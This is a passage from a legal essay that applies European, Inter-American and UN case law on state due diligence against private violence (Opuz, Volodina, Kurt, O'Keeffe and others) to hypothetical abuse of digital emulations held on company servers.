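The Committee relied on the comment in *Njamba and Balikosa v Sweden* (2010). Ms Njamba and her daughter came from Équateur province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and had applied for asylum in Sweden in 2005. After Sweden refused, they told the Committee that people might kill them in revenge for her husband's political activities. Sweden doubted this story, which its authorities had never heard during the asylum proceedings. It also argued that Article 3's ban on deportation did not cover revenge by private individuals unless the Congolese government consented or acquiesced. The Committee had said much the same in earlier cases.

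The UN Committee against Torture left the disputed story aside and relied on UN reports of alarming levels of sexual violence, committed by both civilians and armed men, in areas with and without fighting. It recalled its statement in General Comment No. 2 that a state's lack of due diligence enables private abusers to act with impunity. It concluded that it could not identify any part of the country as safe for the two complainants, and that deporting them would breach Article 3.

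Bauer reads this as a finding that the Congolese authorities were not exercising due diligence. The Committee probably thought so, but it never said so directly. It cited the conflict in the country as the reason for its conclusion and did not discuss what the police or prosecutors had done about any reported rape. Sweden had also conceded that police and soldiers committed some of the sexual violence in Équateur, so the case was not only about private abusers.

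The decision is better evidence about how specific an official's knowledge must be. Reports of a widespread practice were enough, even though nobody had identified a future attacker or an officer who would ignore the attack. Gaer defends this approach, arguing that looking for direct acquiescence in each act of abuse is inadequate. A speaker at the symposium where she presented her paper disagreed. He agreed that states should exercise due diligence, but thought that a failure to do so could rarely be called a human-rights violation.

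The Committee decided a similar case from the Congo in 2011, again against Sweden. According to Bauer, it noted that sexual violence was still widespread despite the authorities' efforts to combat it, efforts that many American courts would have accepted as a defence. In *Dewage v Australia* (2013), the Committee referred to the same duty of diligence when discussing whether Sri Lanka would be responsible for the danger from a non-state group.

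The Committee also applies the standard when it reviews states' reports. In 2012 it acknowledged that Greece had taken some measures against domestic violence and trafficking, including legislation. But the abuse persisted and Greece investigated and prosecuted few cases, so the Committee asked for prompt police responses, public campaigns and services for victims. Such reviews are weaker evidence of what the Convention requires, because the Committee can recommend an improvement without deciding that any official has acquiesced in torture.

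### What officials would need to know about an operator

A state could be responsible under paragraph 18 for an ordinary operator's actions only if someone in an official role had reasonable grounds to believe that the technician is doing what the employee describes and that it causes severe pain. An employee's detailed eyewitness account is probably enough for the first point. A general suspicion that companies will mistreat emulations for profit is probably not enough, because a motive does not show that anyone has acted on it.

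Paragraph 18 differs most from the American tests on the second point. Under most of those tests, an officer who sincerely believes that software feels nothing has a good defence. Under paragraph 18, liability depends on the evidence the officer has. If most experts thought that emulations could suffer, and the officer had been told so, the officer's own belief that they could not would make no difference.

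If experts were evenly divided on whether emulations feel pain, there would arguably still be reasonable grounds for belief, which can fall well short of proof. The police would then have to investigate. A prosecutor who later dropped the case because nobody could prove the pain to a criminal standard would not necessarily have lacked diligence.

The evidence need not concern a particular victim. Suppose several former employees of different companies tell a parliamentary inquiry that technicians routinely use pain to discipline emulations. If *Njamba* is a guide, the government would have to act against the practice, even if nobody had identified the next victim in advance and it could not find every server.

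Holding a state responsible is much harder if its officials have heard nothing. Other parts of the comment come close to imposing a duty to look for abuse. The Committee Against Torture requires states to prevent torture in "all contexts of custody or control", including schools and homes for the elderly, and wherever a failure to intervene increases the danger of private harm. It also recommends that states adapt their monitoring of places like prisons to address private violence. A server that holds 10,000 people who can't leave fits those descriptions well. But under paragraph 18, officials acquiesce only once they have some reason to suspect abuse, and a state that licenses no operators and inspects no servers may never have such a reason.

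## Opuz v Turkey and later domestic-violence cases

Paragraph 18 of the Committee Against Torture's General Comment No. 2 does not specify how much officials must do once they have reason to suspect private violence. European judges have faced that question many times, mostly in cases about violent husbands and partners. In the leading judgment, *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey even though police and prosecutors had responded in some way to almost every complaint.

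### The assaults and the official responses

Nahide Opuz lived in Diyarbakır, in south-east Turkey. Her mother had married a man identified in the judgment as A.O., and in 1990 Opuz began a relationship with his son, H.O. They married in 1995 and had three children. Turkey did not dispute the following facts.

| Date | What H.O. did | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | With his father, beat Opuz and her mother and threatened to kill them | Prosecuted both men, dropped the assault case when the women withdrew their complaints, and acquitted the men of making threats |
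| April 1996 | Beat Opuz so badly that her life was in danger | Held him for about a month and released him because she had recovered. She then withdrew her complaint, and the court closed the case |
| February 1998 | Pulled a knife on Opuz in a fight that injured him and both women | Prosecuted nobody, citing a lack of evidence |
| March 1998 | Drove his car into both women and seriously injured the mother | Jailed him for 25 days and tried him for attempted murder. Both women withdrew their complaints, but the court convicted him of injuring the mother and in the end only fined him |
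| October 2001 | Stabbed Opuz seven times | Took his statement, released him and later fined him |

The fine for the stabbing was about 385 euros, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release on the case, *Chamber judgment* (2009). H.O. could pay it in eight instalments.

The women kept withdrawing their complaints, and under Turkish law prosecutors could not continue without a complaint unless the assault had left the victim ill or unfit for work for at least ten days. After the stabbing, the mother's lawyer told prosecutors that H.O. had forced both women to withdraw by threatening to kill them. The mother had also asked for protection in 1998, after the attack with the car, but a police chief reported that she was slandering H.O. and had "wasted" the security forces' time.

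In November 2001 she complained that H.O. was prowling around her home with knives and guns. A prosecutor charged him with making death threats but left him free. On 27 February 2002 she wrote to the prosecutor's office that her life was in immediate danger and asked the police to tap her telephone and take action against H.O. The prosecutor asked the telephone company for a list of the numbers that would call her over the next month.

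Twelve days later, on 11 March, she was moving her furniture out to leave for Izmir. A taxi signalled to the removal truck to stop. H.O. got out, opened the truck's door and shot her dead. The same day, a prosecutor decided there was no concrete evidence to charge him over threats Opuz herself had reported in November. In April the prosecutor's office wrote to the telephone company again because the company had not replied.

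A court convicted H.O. of murder in 2008. It reduced his life sentence to 15 years and 10 months, partly because it found the victim had provoked him, and released him while he appealed. He soon began threatening Opuz again.

### The test from *Osman*

To decide whether Turkey should have protected the mother, the judges used a test from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Under this test, a state breaches its duty to protect someone's life from a private attacker if two things are true:

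1. The authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual from a third party's criminal acts.
2. They failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk.

The judges said the duty must not put an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the police, because human conduct is unpredictable and the police have to set priorities. The police must also respect the rights of suspects.

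The Osman family lost their claim under Article 2, on the right to life, by seventeen votes to three, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*. Paul Paget-Lewis, a London teacher, had become obsessed with his pupil Ahmet Osman, and eventually shot the boy's father dead and wounded the boy. Somebody had vandalised the family's home in the months before, but nothing connected Paget-Lewis to it. His dark remarks had seemed to be about other people. A psychiatrist had examined him three times and found no mental illness. The judges thought it unreasonable to expect the police to recognise a danger that a psychiatrist had not.

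An operator's lawyers could draw a useful analogy to the psychiatrist. If an independent expert had examined the company's software and reported that it felt nothing, the police could argue that they were entitled to rely on the expert. The argument would be much weaker if the company had chosen and paid the expert, or if other experts had told the police the opposite.

The "ought to have known" test is still stricter on officials than the American definition of acquiescence, which does not cover an officer who was merely careless. But the family had to identify a decisive moment when the police should have seen the danger, and a series of missed opportunities was not enough.

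### Why Turkey lost

In *Opuz*, the first part of the test was easy to meet. The violence had escalated for years, and the mother had told the authorities in writing that H.O. would kill her. The judges could not be certain that better policing would have saved her, but it was enough that the authorities had failed to take reasonable measures with "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. An emulation's lawyer would need this rule, because nobody can prove what a police search would have achieved against a company that can wipe its disks in minutes.

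Turkey mainly argued that the authorities could not continue once the women had withdrawn their complaints, and that doing so would have violated the couple's right to family life. The judges listed factors that prosecutors in other European countries consider when deciding whether to continue without the victim, such as how serious the offence was, whether the attacker used a weapon and whether he was likely to do it again. The more serious the offence or the greater the risk of another one, the stronger the reason to continue.

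The Turkish authorities had instead treated the violence as a "family matter". They never considered why the women had withdrawn their complaints, even though the mother's lawyer had told them why and the withdrawals came when H.O. was free. Under a family-protection law in force since 1998, they could have barred him from approaching the mother without waiting for her to ask. The judges also blamed the ten-day rule itself, and therefore the legislature as well as the police. They found a breach of Article 2.

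Opuz had survived, so her own claim was under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The judges acknowledged that the police and prosecutors "did not remain totally passive". They had sent her for medical examinations, brought charges, detained H.O. twice and fined him. But none of this stopped him, and the judges called the response "manifestly inadequate" to the gravity of what he had done and said the Turkish courts' decisions showed "a certain degree of tolerance".

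Turkey could have pointed to a long list of efforts before the US Board of Immigration Appeals, which has excused governments for ineffective efforts. The European judges compared what officials did with what those officials knew. H.O. had learned that none of the officials' steps would have serious consequences for him.

Finally, the judges found discrimination under Article 14, for the first time in a domestic-violence case. The problem was how officials behaved, as Turkish law did not explicitly treat women worse than men in this respect. According to reports that Turkey did not challenge, police officers tried to persuade women to go home, judges handled urgent requests for protection like divorce cases, and courts reduced sentences on grounds of honour. The judges held that this passivity mainly harmed women and was discriminatory even if unintended. They awarded Opuz 30,000 euros for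 the harm to her and 6,500 euros in costs, less the legal aid she had already received.

Article 14 also covers discrimination based on any "other status". If police investigated assaults on human beings but routinely sent emulations back to their operators, a lawyer could argue discrimination without proving that any officer was prejudiced. The government would reply that discrimination means treating people in relevantly similar situations differently, and that emulations are not in a similar situation to human beings. The government would find it hard to argue this about pain if the court had already accepted that emulations feel it.

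### A treaty that does not mention officials

In *Opuz*, the judges interpreted the European Convention on Human Rights, not the UN definition of torture. Article 3 of the European Convention is a single sentence and does not mention public officials. Article 1 obliges states to "secure" the Convention's rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. In paragraph 159, the judges combined the two articles and concluded that states must take measures against ill-treatment by private individuals.

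H.O.'s violence was severe enough to fall under Article 3, and Turkey was responsible because it had not done enough to stop him. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a Turkish official had acquiesced in the violence. The circularity objection to paragraph 18 does not arise in the European system, because the state's duty there does not depend on a finding of acquiescence.

A lawyer before the Committee Against Torture could still cite *Opuz* to show what diligence requires in practice, but would first need paragraph 18, or a similar authority, to show that a lack of diligence amounts to acquiescence. A government that rejects paragraph 18 could accept *Opuz* as a correct reading of the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting that the same rule applies under the Convention Against Torture.

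For an emulation on a server in Europe, it might be simplest to use the European Convention directly. It protects "everyone", which leaves room to argue that emulations are included. The American Convention on Human Rights is less promising because it defines a person as "every human being".

### From a known victim to a known pattern

Five months after *Opuz*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied a similar test in *González and others v Mexico*, usually called the *Cotton Field* case. The case concerned three young women whose bodies were found in November 2001 in a cotton field in Ciudad Juárez, a border city where hundreds of women had been murdered since 1993.

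The judges found that before the three victims disappeared, Mexico knew that women in the city were in danger but did not know of a real and immediate danger to these three. They criticised Mexico for having no general policy of prevention, which it was required to have even without a known victim, but did not hold it responsible for the disappearances on that ground alone. Once the families had reported their daughters missing, officials knew enough and had to search at once. They mostly completed formalities, and some suggested that the girls had gone off with boyfriends. The judges therefore found that Mexico had failed to protect the three victims.

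In version B of the server case, the employee's report has the same function as the missing-person report. The police might already have known that some operators abuse emulations, but from the report they learn of a particular company, technician and victim.

*Volodina v Russia* (2019) extended the approach in a way that would be useful to emulations, because the victim survived and the whole case was about ill-treatment. Valeriya Volodina's former partner, S., beat her, kidnapped her, put a GPS tracker in her bag and published her private photographs. One kick to her stomach ended her pregnancy. She reported at least seven episodes of violence or threats in a little over two years, but the only criminal case the police opened was about the photographs.

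The European Court of Human Rights set out three connected duties under Article 3. A state must have adequate laws against ill-treatment by private individuals and apply them. It must take reasonable measures against a real and immediate risk of ill-treatment that it knows of or ought to know of. It must also investigate effectively when somebody makes an arguable claim. Russia had failed in all three. It had no law on domestic violence, and since 2017 an assault on a relative had been a crime only if it caused bodily harm or was the second within twelve months. Victims of the less serious offences had to collect the evidence and prosecute the case themselves.

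The police also found reasons to drop complaints. When S. replaced her broken car window and returned her papers, they decided no offence had taken place. When she reported that he had cut her car's brake hose, they treated it as minor property damage and closed the file because she had not submitted a valuation. An officer could easily treat harm to an emulation as property damage too, and ask the company whether its software still works.

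According to Strasbourg Observers (2019), a blog about the court, one judge argued in a separate opinion in *Volodina* that the *Osman* test does not work for domestic violence. The judge thought the court should ask whether the authorities knew that a segment of the population suffers repeated violence, instead of looking for an immediate risk to one person. The court has not adopted this approach. It would help emulations a great deal, since a government may know how operators behave long before it can name a victim. But it would also nearly abolish the limit on impossible burdens, because every government knows that some men beat their partners.

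### *Kurt v Austria*

The court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, kept the test in *Kurt v Austria* (2021) but adapted it. As LSE's *Kurt v Austria* recounts, the case concerned a man who killed his child at school although a protection order kept him away from the family home. A few days earlier, his wife had reported to the police that he had choked and raped her. The police photographed her injuries and questioned the whole family the same day. They also checked whether he had any registered guns, took his keys and barred him from the home.

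The European Court of Human Rights made three points that an emulation's lawyer would want to use:

- The authorities must assess the risk themselves. The assessment has to be "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive", so they cannot rely only on what the victim tells them.
- A risk can be "immediate" even if nobody can predict the time and place of the next attack, because domestic violence tends to recur and escalate.
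- An abuser's calm manner with the police may be misleading, and should not decide the matter.

But Austria won by ten votes to seven, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Kurt v Austria*. The majority held that the duty is one of means, not result. It judged the officers by what they knew at the time, and found nothing to suggest that the man would get a gun and go to the school. He had slapped the children, but his threats were aimed at his wife.

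*Kurt* settles, at least for the European Convention, whether states are judged by their results, a question the Committee Against Torture has left open. Felice Gaer expected the Committee to judge states that way, and parts of *Opuz* can suggest the same approach, since the judges stressed that nothing had stopped H.O. After *Kurt*, a state that assesses the danger properly and responds in proportion to it is not in breach merely because the abuser gets round its measures.

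*Kurt* also limits what the police can infer about the risk to one victim from the risk to another. If they know that a technician hurts one emulation, they do not automatically know of a real and immediate risk to the other 9,999. They probably do know of such a risk if the technician says that he hurts any emulation that stops working.

### Judgments from 2024 to 2026

More recent cases apply these rules without changing them much. *Domestic violence* (2025), a case-law guide by the staff of the European Court of Human Rights, summarises several. In *Vieru v Moldova* (2024), Moldovan law did not deal properly with psychological violence, or with mild physical violence that went on for years. The point about psychological violence would matter to victims who have no physical bodies. In *Hasmik Khachatryan v Armenia* (2024), the court held that a victim must be able to claim compensation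 from her abuser for suffering as well as for financial loss.

In *N.D. v Switzerland* (2025), a woman's former partner had held her for eleven hours in 2007 and raped her. PILA's *ECHR* (2025) reports that he had a criminal record, which several authorities knew about but she did not. The judges found a breach of the right to life even though she survived, partly because the authorities had not coordinated with one another. An emulation would be in a similar position if a labour inspectorate knew that the technician controlling its computer had lost an earlier job for cruelty, since the emulation could hardly look up the technician's record itself.

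Delay is the most common failing in these cases. According to PILA's *ECtHR Finds Slovakia Failed to Effectively Address Domestic Violence* (2026), proceedings in *J.S. v Slovakia* began in 2014, and Slovak courts acquitted the husband three times despite extensive testimony and medical evidence. The European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had not investigated promptly or thoroughly and had paid too little attention to the context of domestic violence. Italy lost a case in July 2026 after an inadequate response left a mother and her children in a shelter for over three years, according to the Court's *Ubeda and Others v. Italy* (2026).

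States win some of these cases. In August 2025 the court decided two complaints against Iceland on the same day. It found a breach in one, where delays and administrative confusion had let the time limits for prosecution expire. It found no breach in the other, because the investigation, though slow, was effective as a whole.

### Whether domestic violence is torture

Opuz argued that H.O. had tortured her. The court found only that his violence was serious enough to fall under Article 3, and in *Volodina* it called the treatment "inhuman". Under the European Convention, the state is in breach whether the treatment is classed as torture or as inhuman. The distinction matters more under the UN Convention, because the duties to prosecute or extradite apply only to torture.

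Some judges have wanted courts to find torture in these cases. In a separate opinion in *Volodina*, reproduced by Lexploria, Judge Serghides warned that wrongly classifying torture as inhuman treatment would weaken the victim's protection. Judge Medina Quiroga also argued in *Cotton Field* that the Inter-American Court should have called the treatment of the three women torture. Whether to classify such treatment as torture is still an open question in Europe, according to *The Evolving Jurisprudence of the European Court of Human Rights*, a scholarly chapter on these cases.

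Nils Melzer, then the UN special rapporteur on torture, made the broadest claim in a 2019 report to the General Assembly on domestic violence. He concluded that domestic violence always amounts at least to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and very often to physical or psychological torture. In his view, torture depends heavily on the victim's powerlessness, and someone isolated, threatened and controlled by a partner at home can be as powerless as a prisoner.

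"Always" is probably too strong, since a single shove in an argument is an assault but may not be severe enough to meet the threshold. If Melzer is right, what the technician does to an emulation is torture in substance, and more clearly so than most domestic violence, because the technician can pause the emulation and decide what it perceives, which no husband can do to his wife. But Melzer was describing only the conduct, which he kept separate from the state's responsibility for it, so his argument does not remove the requirement that a public official be involved.

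### How far a server resembles a home

Domestic violence and the abuse of emulations both happen out of sight, in a place that the authorities are inclined to consider private. An officer who would once have called a beating a family matter might call a technician's behaviour an internal matter for the company. In both cases the victim depends on the abuser, and one person or firm controls whether anybody else hears about the abuse. The judges in *Opuz* described the applicant as a "vulnerable" individual entitled to state protection, partly because of her past injuries and her fear of more. An emulation that cannot leave its server has at least as good a claim to that protection.

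The closest parallel is with the withdrawn complaints. H.O. had to threaten the women to make them withdraw, but an operator could edit the emulation so that it no longer wished to complain, or restore an earlier copy. If the police then asked whether anything was wrong, the emulation would sincerely answer no.

Under *Opuz* and *Kurt*, an emulation's change of mind should not end the investigation. The women in *Opuz* withdrew their complaints while H.O. was free, which made the withdrawals suspicious. The emulation's change of mind would be suspicious for a similar reason if it was still running on the operator's machine. The police could ask for the log of changes to its software, or question a copy saved before it changed its mind. This would be an unusual risk assessment, but it is what the judges meant by an assessment that does not depend on the victim's word.

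Editing also raises a problem that the human cases do not. If the operator really has removed the emulation's capacity to suffer, there is no longer a risk of pain to prevent, and the government could argue that its duty to protect has lapsed. The duty to investigate the earlier assault would remain, and the editing might itself be degrading treatment. No court has had to decide what a state owes a victim whose abuser has removed her capacity to suffer.

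The domestic-violence cases differ from emulation mostly in what the authorities knew and what they could do. The Turkish police knew who the victim was. Doctors recorded her injuries after each attack and certified how many days she could not work. Neighbours helped get her to hospital after the stabbing, and her mother could go to the prosecutor's office. The judges noted that domestic violence often stays hidden in "closed circuits", but in every case they have decided, the abuse became known. An emulation has no doctor or neighbours, and its relatives may not know that it exists.

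The Turkish authorities also had laws they could use, since H.O. had committed ordinary crimes and the family-protection law let a judge bar him from the home. The second part of the *Osman* test requires only measures within the authorities' powers. An officer might have very few such measures available if hurting an emulation is not a crime and no law lets the police enter a data centre to protect one. *Opuz* and *Volodina* allow judges to blame the legislature, but in both cases the victim was plainly a person and the legislature had protected her badly. Blaming it for not extending the criminal law to a new kind of victim would be a bigger step.

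A smaller difference concerns the word "immediate". The judges in *Kurt* relaxed it because research shows how domestic violence escalates. There is no comparable research on operators, so an emulation's lawyer could not assume that one assault will lead to worse. The lawyer might not need that assumption if the technician routinely uses pain to get work done.

These differences hardly affect version B. The employee has identified the victim, even if only by a file name, and if the criminal law covers the abuse, the police have a law to enforce. An officer who phones the company and accepts its denial acts much as the Turkish police did when they took H.O.'s statement and let him go. The risk may be less obvious to the officer, who has had only one report, than it was to the Turkish police, who had received reports for years. But under *Volodina* a single arguable claim is enough to require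 an effective investigation, and a telephone call to the suspect's employer does not meet that requirement.

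## When failure to regulate makes a state responsible

In version C of the server case, nobody has reported the technician, so there is no complaint that the police could have mishandled. The state has no criminal offence that covers what he does and no licensing rule for his employer. The emulation's lawyer would lose at the first step of the *Osman* test, because the authorities did not know of a danger to any particular victim and had not ignored any warning.

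The European Court of Human Rights also requires states to have laws and supervision that protect people from private abuse, whether or not anyone yet knows who is in danger. Russia breached this duty in *Volodina*, but its police had also failed a woman who kept reporting her attacker. Version C is harder because the lawyer can complain only about the missing regulation.

### A care home and two clinics

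*X and Y v the Netherlands* (1985) concerned a gap in Dutch criminal law. Y, a girl with a mental disability, lived in a private home for disabled children. In December 1977, just after her sixteenth birthday, the director's son-in-law forced her to have sex with him. Her father went to the police because she could not make a complaint herself. But for the offence that best fitted the facts, the law required victims aged sixteen or over to make the complaint themselves, so nobody could start a prosecution.

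The Dutch government argued that the facts were exceptional and the gap in the law unforeseeable. The judges disagreed and found that the Netherlands had breached Y's right to respect for her private life. According to the summary in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), the Netherlands should have known about the risk of sexual abuse in a privately run home and should have passed legislation to address it.

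The gap in version C is much larger than the one in the Dutch code, which did punish most sexual violence. But a government could offer an excuse that the Netherlands did not have, because everyone agreed that Y was a person whom the criminal law was supposed to protect.

Making the conduct a crime may not be enough either, to judge from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Storck v. Germany* (2005). In 1977, after serious family conflicts, Waltraud Storck's father had her placed in a locked ward of a private clinic in Bremen, where she stayed for about twenty months. She was eighteen when she arrived. She had not signed a consent form, no judge had ordered her detention, and the clinic had no authority to hold people under the local law on psychiatric detention. The staff gave her strong drugs and tied her up when she tried to escape. In 1994 a professor of psychiatry concluded that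 she had never had schizophrenia.

Germany pointed out that unlawful detention carried a sentence of up to ten years and that victims could sue. The judges replied that penalties after the event do not effectively protect somebody who is locked up, drugged and unable to get help from outside. They held that the state had to supervise such clinics regularly, not just license them. German law did contain safeguards for psychiatric patients, but these applied only to patients whom a judge had ordered into hospital, which left the people whose detention nobody had checked with the least protection. A state could easily repeat this mistake by inspecting the servers that hold emulations for its prison service but not those of ordinary companies.

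In *Ximenes-Lopes v Brazil* (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered the death of Damião Ximenes Lopes, who died three days after entering a private psychiatric clinic that operated within Brazil's public health system. Quimbee's *Ximenes-Lopes v. Brazil* recounts that his mother found him bleeding, bruised and filthy, with his hands bound. The director prescribed medicine without examining him and left, and no doctor was there when he died a few hours later. According to Loyola Law School's *Ximenes Lopes v. Brazil*, the court found Brazil responsible both for his treatment and for an investigation so poor that it left the crime unpunished.

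The clinic served the public system, so it is more like the prison contractor in version A than the company in version C. But the same court later considered a death in a purely private Ecuadorian hospital. It said the state was not directly responsible for what the staff did but had a duty to supervise the hospital. In a more recent case about a Chilean health insurer, described in ESCR-Net's *Vera Rojas and Others vs. Chile*, the court applied the duty to regulate and supervise to all health care, public or private.

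These cases all concern services that a state has undertaken to secure for its people, such as health care. A company that sells the work of emulations provides no such service to the emulations, so its lawyers would argue that the cases do not apply to it.

### Abuse at an Irish school

*O'Keeffe v Ireland* is the best test of whether missing regulation is enough to make a state responsible, because the authorities had no warning about the abuser. In the first half of 1973, the principal of a primary school in County Cork, whom the judgment calls LH, sexually assaulted nine-year-old Louise O'Keeffe about twenty times during music lessons. The state paid for the school, set the curriculum and licensed the teachers, but a Catholic bishop owned the school and a local priest managed it. In the early 1970s, 94 percent of Irish primary schools were National Schools like this one, and the Catholic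 Church owned and managed about nine in ten of them.

A parent had told the priest in 1971 that LH had abused her child. The priest took no action and did not inform any state authority. A state inspector visited O'Keeffe's school six times between 1969 and 1973 and thought LH's teaching satisfactory. When more parents came forward in September 1973, LH resigned. He soon found a job at another school, where he taught until 1995. Nobody went to the police until that year. Prosecutors then charged LH with 386 offences against some 21 pupils, and he pleaded guilty to sample charges and went to prison.

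O'Keeffe sued the Irish state and lost. The Irish Supreme Court held that the state was not liable for LH's acts, because the church's managers, not the minister for education, had direct control of the teachers. She then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Ireland had never set up a system that could have caught him.

The European judges accepted that until 1995 the state neither knew nor should have known that LH was a danger to her. But they held, by eleven votes to six, that Irish law, and especially its means of detecting and reporting abuse, did not protect children from a risk that the authorities should have known about in 1973.

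Ireland relied on two safeguards, a 1970 guidance note on how to complain about a teacher and a system of school inspectors. The note directed parents to the school's manager, who was usually the parish priest. The inspectors reported on academic standards and were not required to ask how teachers treated the children or to tell parents when they were coming. The judges said that a state that hands its primary schools over to private bodies must at least have effective ways of detecting ill-treatment and reporting it to a state-controlled body.

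As in *Opuz*, the judges required only a real prospect of a better outcome, and action on the 1971 complaint might well have prevented the abuse two years later. They found no fault with the police investigation, which began as soon as somebody complained to the police. Ireland therefore breached Article 3 of the European Convention only by failing to set up safeguards beforehand.

Ursula Kilkelly, an Irish law professor, wrote on Strasbourg Observers that the judgment was groundbreaking and had established the state's duty to protect children from abuse "beyond doubt". Uitz (2014) was more cautious in *O'Keeffe v Ireland Brings Closure to Some, Uncertainties to Others*, particularly about the court's reasoning on positive obligations.

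### What Ireland should have known in 1973

The majority and the dissenting judges agreed that they had to ignore what later scandals revealed about abuse in schools. Most of the evidence about what Ireland knew in 1973 concerned sexual crime in general. In 1931 the head of the Irish police gave an official committee figures from 800 police stations and told it that there was an alarming amount of sexual crime, that much of it was against children, and that only a fraction of it was prosecuted. Court archives showed that prosecutions continued at a high level into the 1960s. People had also complained to the authorities about abuse in schools. Most of the complaints concerned industrial schools, closed institutions where the courts sent children for reasons such as poverty or truancy, but a few concerned National Schools.

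The majority reasoned that a state that knew how often adults abused children should have realised that some would do so in schools if it did not protect the pupils.

Five of the dissenting judges called it "Kafkaesque" to blame Ireland for not meeting standards that the court had developed only in later decades. They did not think that a state that knew about sexual crime should therefore have expected it from a teacher in an ordinary day school. The reports available in 1973 were mainly about closed institutions, which they considered fundamentally different. They had seen no evidence that stricter state supervision reduces abuse, or that the parents would have told the state about LH if the rules had encouraged them to. The parents could have gone to the police but had not. The dissenters thought the majority had abandoned the limits in *Osman* and required states to be constantly vigilant.

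The sixth dissenter, Peter Charleton, an Irish judge appointed for the case, argued from the wording of Article 3, under which nobody shall be "subjected to" torture. He thought that a state does not subject someone to torture by being careless, and that there has to be a grave moral failure. He also pointed out that Ireland, unlike the Netherlands in *X and Y*, had made the abuse a crime. In his view, the 1970 guidance was about teachers who were late, lazy or drunk, and no sensible parent would have taken it as a reason not to report a crime to the police.

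The dissenters seem right that the general crime figures were little evidence of abuse by head teachers. But a government doesn't have to predict who the abuser will be to see that children need somebody outside the school to tell, and Ireland had given the job of hearing complaints to the school's own manager.

The dissenters' main distinction would help an emulation. They thought that reports from closed institutions were a poor guide to day schools, where children went home to their parents every afternoon. A server is about as closed as an institution can be. Governments have more than a century of reports on abuse in prisons, asylums and children's homes, so they would struggle to claim that they never expected abuse from people with complete and unobserved power over others.

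A better objection to applying *O'Keeffe* is that Ireland made primary education compulsory and most parents had no realistic alternative to the local National School, whereas in version C the state has not put anybody on the company's servers. The judges did say that the duty to protect is particularly important in a public service like education. But they began with a general duty to protect "children and other vulnerable persons" from private individuals, and in *Volodina* the court later faulted Russia's laws on violence between partners, where no public service was involved. Applying *O'Keeffe* to a private server would extend the case law, but not by much if judges had already accepted that emulations have rights.

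### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the court as saying that a state may be responsible if it does not take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The state's own wrong is its lack of due diligence, so nobody has to show that the emitting company acted on the state's behalf.

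This is useful to an emulation's lawyer against a government that says it can't be responsible for failing to pass a law. But the opinion isn't binding, and the judges did not decide whether any particular state was in breach. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that breach has to be assessed case by case. The judges also did not create direct obligations for businesses, according to Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025). In a short comment for the University of Auckland, Foster observes that the judges paid relatively little attention to private actors, though she thinks this keeps the focus on governments.

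The duty to regulate emissions also rests on law that does not cover emulations. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* traces the duty to the Paris Agreement, which the judges read as requiring domestic measures that cover private activities, and to a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Pain inside a server does not harm the environment or a neighbouring country. Governments can also measure emissions and have had decades of scientific advice about their effects, while experts may disagree about whether an emulation feels anything. A lawyer can borrow the principle that failing to regulate may itself be wrongful, but still needs a treaty that requires the state to protect emulations.

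### Version C as an argument

Suppose that the European Convention does protect emulations. The lawyer's argument in version C would go like this:

1. The state could have foreseen that operators would abuse emulations.
2. It could have taken reasonable measures against this.
3. It took none.
4. Such measures would have had a real prospect of preventing or reducing what the technician did.
5. So the state breached its duty to protect the emulation.

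The best objection to premise 1 is that the government knew far less than Ireland did. Irish police had been prosecuting sexual crimes against children for decades, but nobody has documented the abuse of an emulation. This is a good defence for a country where the first company secretly started running emulations last month, but it gets weaker once the business is public. In *X and Y*, the European Court of Human Rights expected the Netherlands to legislate for abuse in care homes even though the Dutch government considered the facts exceptional. Even a government that doubts emulations can suffer could foresee the risk if credible experts have told it that they probably can.

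The government could object to premise 2 by saying that its inspectors wouldn't understand what they saw on a server, or that strict rules would drive operators abroad. *Osman* rules out impossible burdens, and it might be unreasonable to expect officials to inspect every private computer. Particular rules for data centres would need careful costing. But premise 2 requires only one reasonable measure, and it would cost fairly little to make torturing an emulation a crime and to name a public body to take complaints.

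The government might deny premise 3 by pointing to its existing laws on hacking, data protection and damage to property. Ireland and Germany had gone much further by making the abuse itself a serious crime, and they still lost. Property law is particularly unhelpful, because the company owns the property and may have told the technician to do what he did.

A more serious reply would be that the legislature was working on it. A state that has appointed a commission and drafted a bill has taken some action, and judges would probably allow it some time, though it is hard to say how much. An Irish inquiry found that the need for child-protection legislation had been clear in the early 1970s, and called the delay until the early 1990s extraordinary. Two years would be quick for a difficult law, but an emulation running at a hundred times human speed would experience them as two centuries.

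The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. The criminal law did not stop LH, and it might not stop a technician who works alone at night. In *O'Keeffe* the judges could point to the 1971 complaint, which a proper system would have passed on to the state. In version C nobody has complained, so a complaints body might have had nothing to investigate. The lawyer could answer that employees kept quiet because there was no one to tell and the technician was breaking no law, but this would be a guess.

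Premise 4 is much stronger if the technician is following company policy, because managers with investors and lawyers will usually drop a practice that could send them to prison. So if the abuse is a business practice, the argument probably succeeds against a state that has known for several years that companies sell emulations' work but has neither criminalised the abuse nor created a way to complain about it. The argument probably fails if the technician is a lone sadist, or if the industry is so new that the state had no time to react.

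### Whether a missing law is acquiescence

Even if the argument succeeds, it proves only a breach of the European Convention, or perhaps of a similar duty under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It does not show the official acquiescence that the Convention Against Torture requires.

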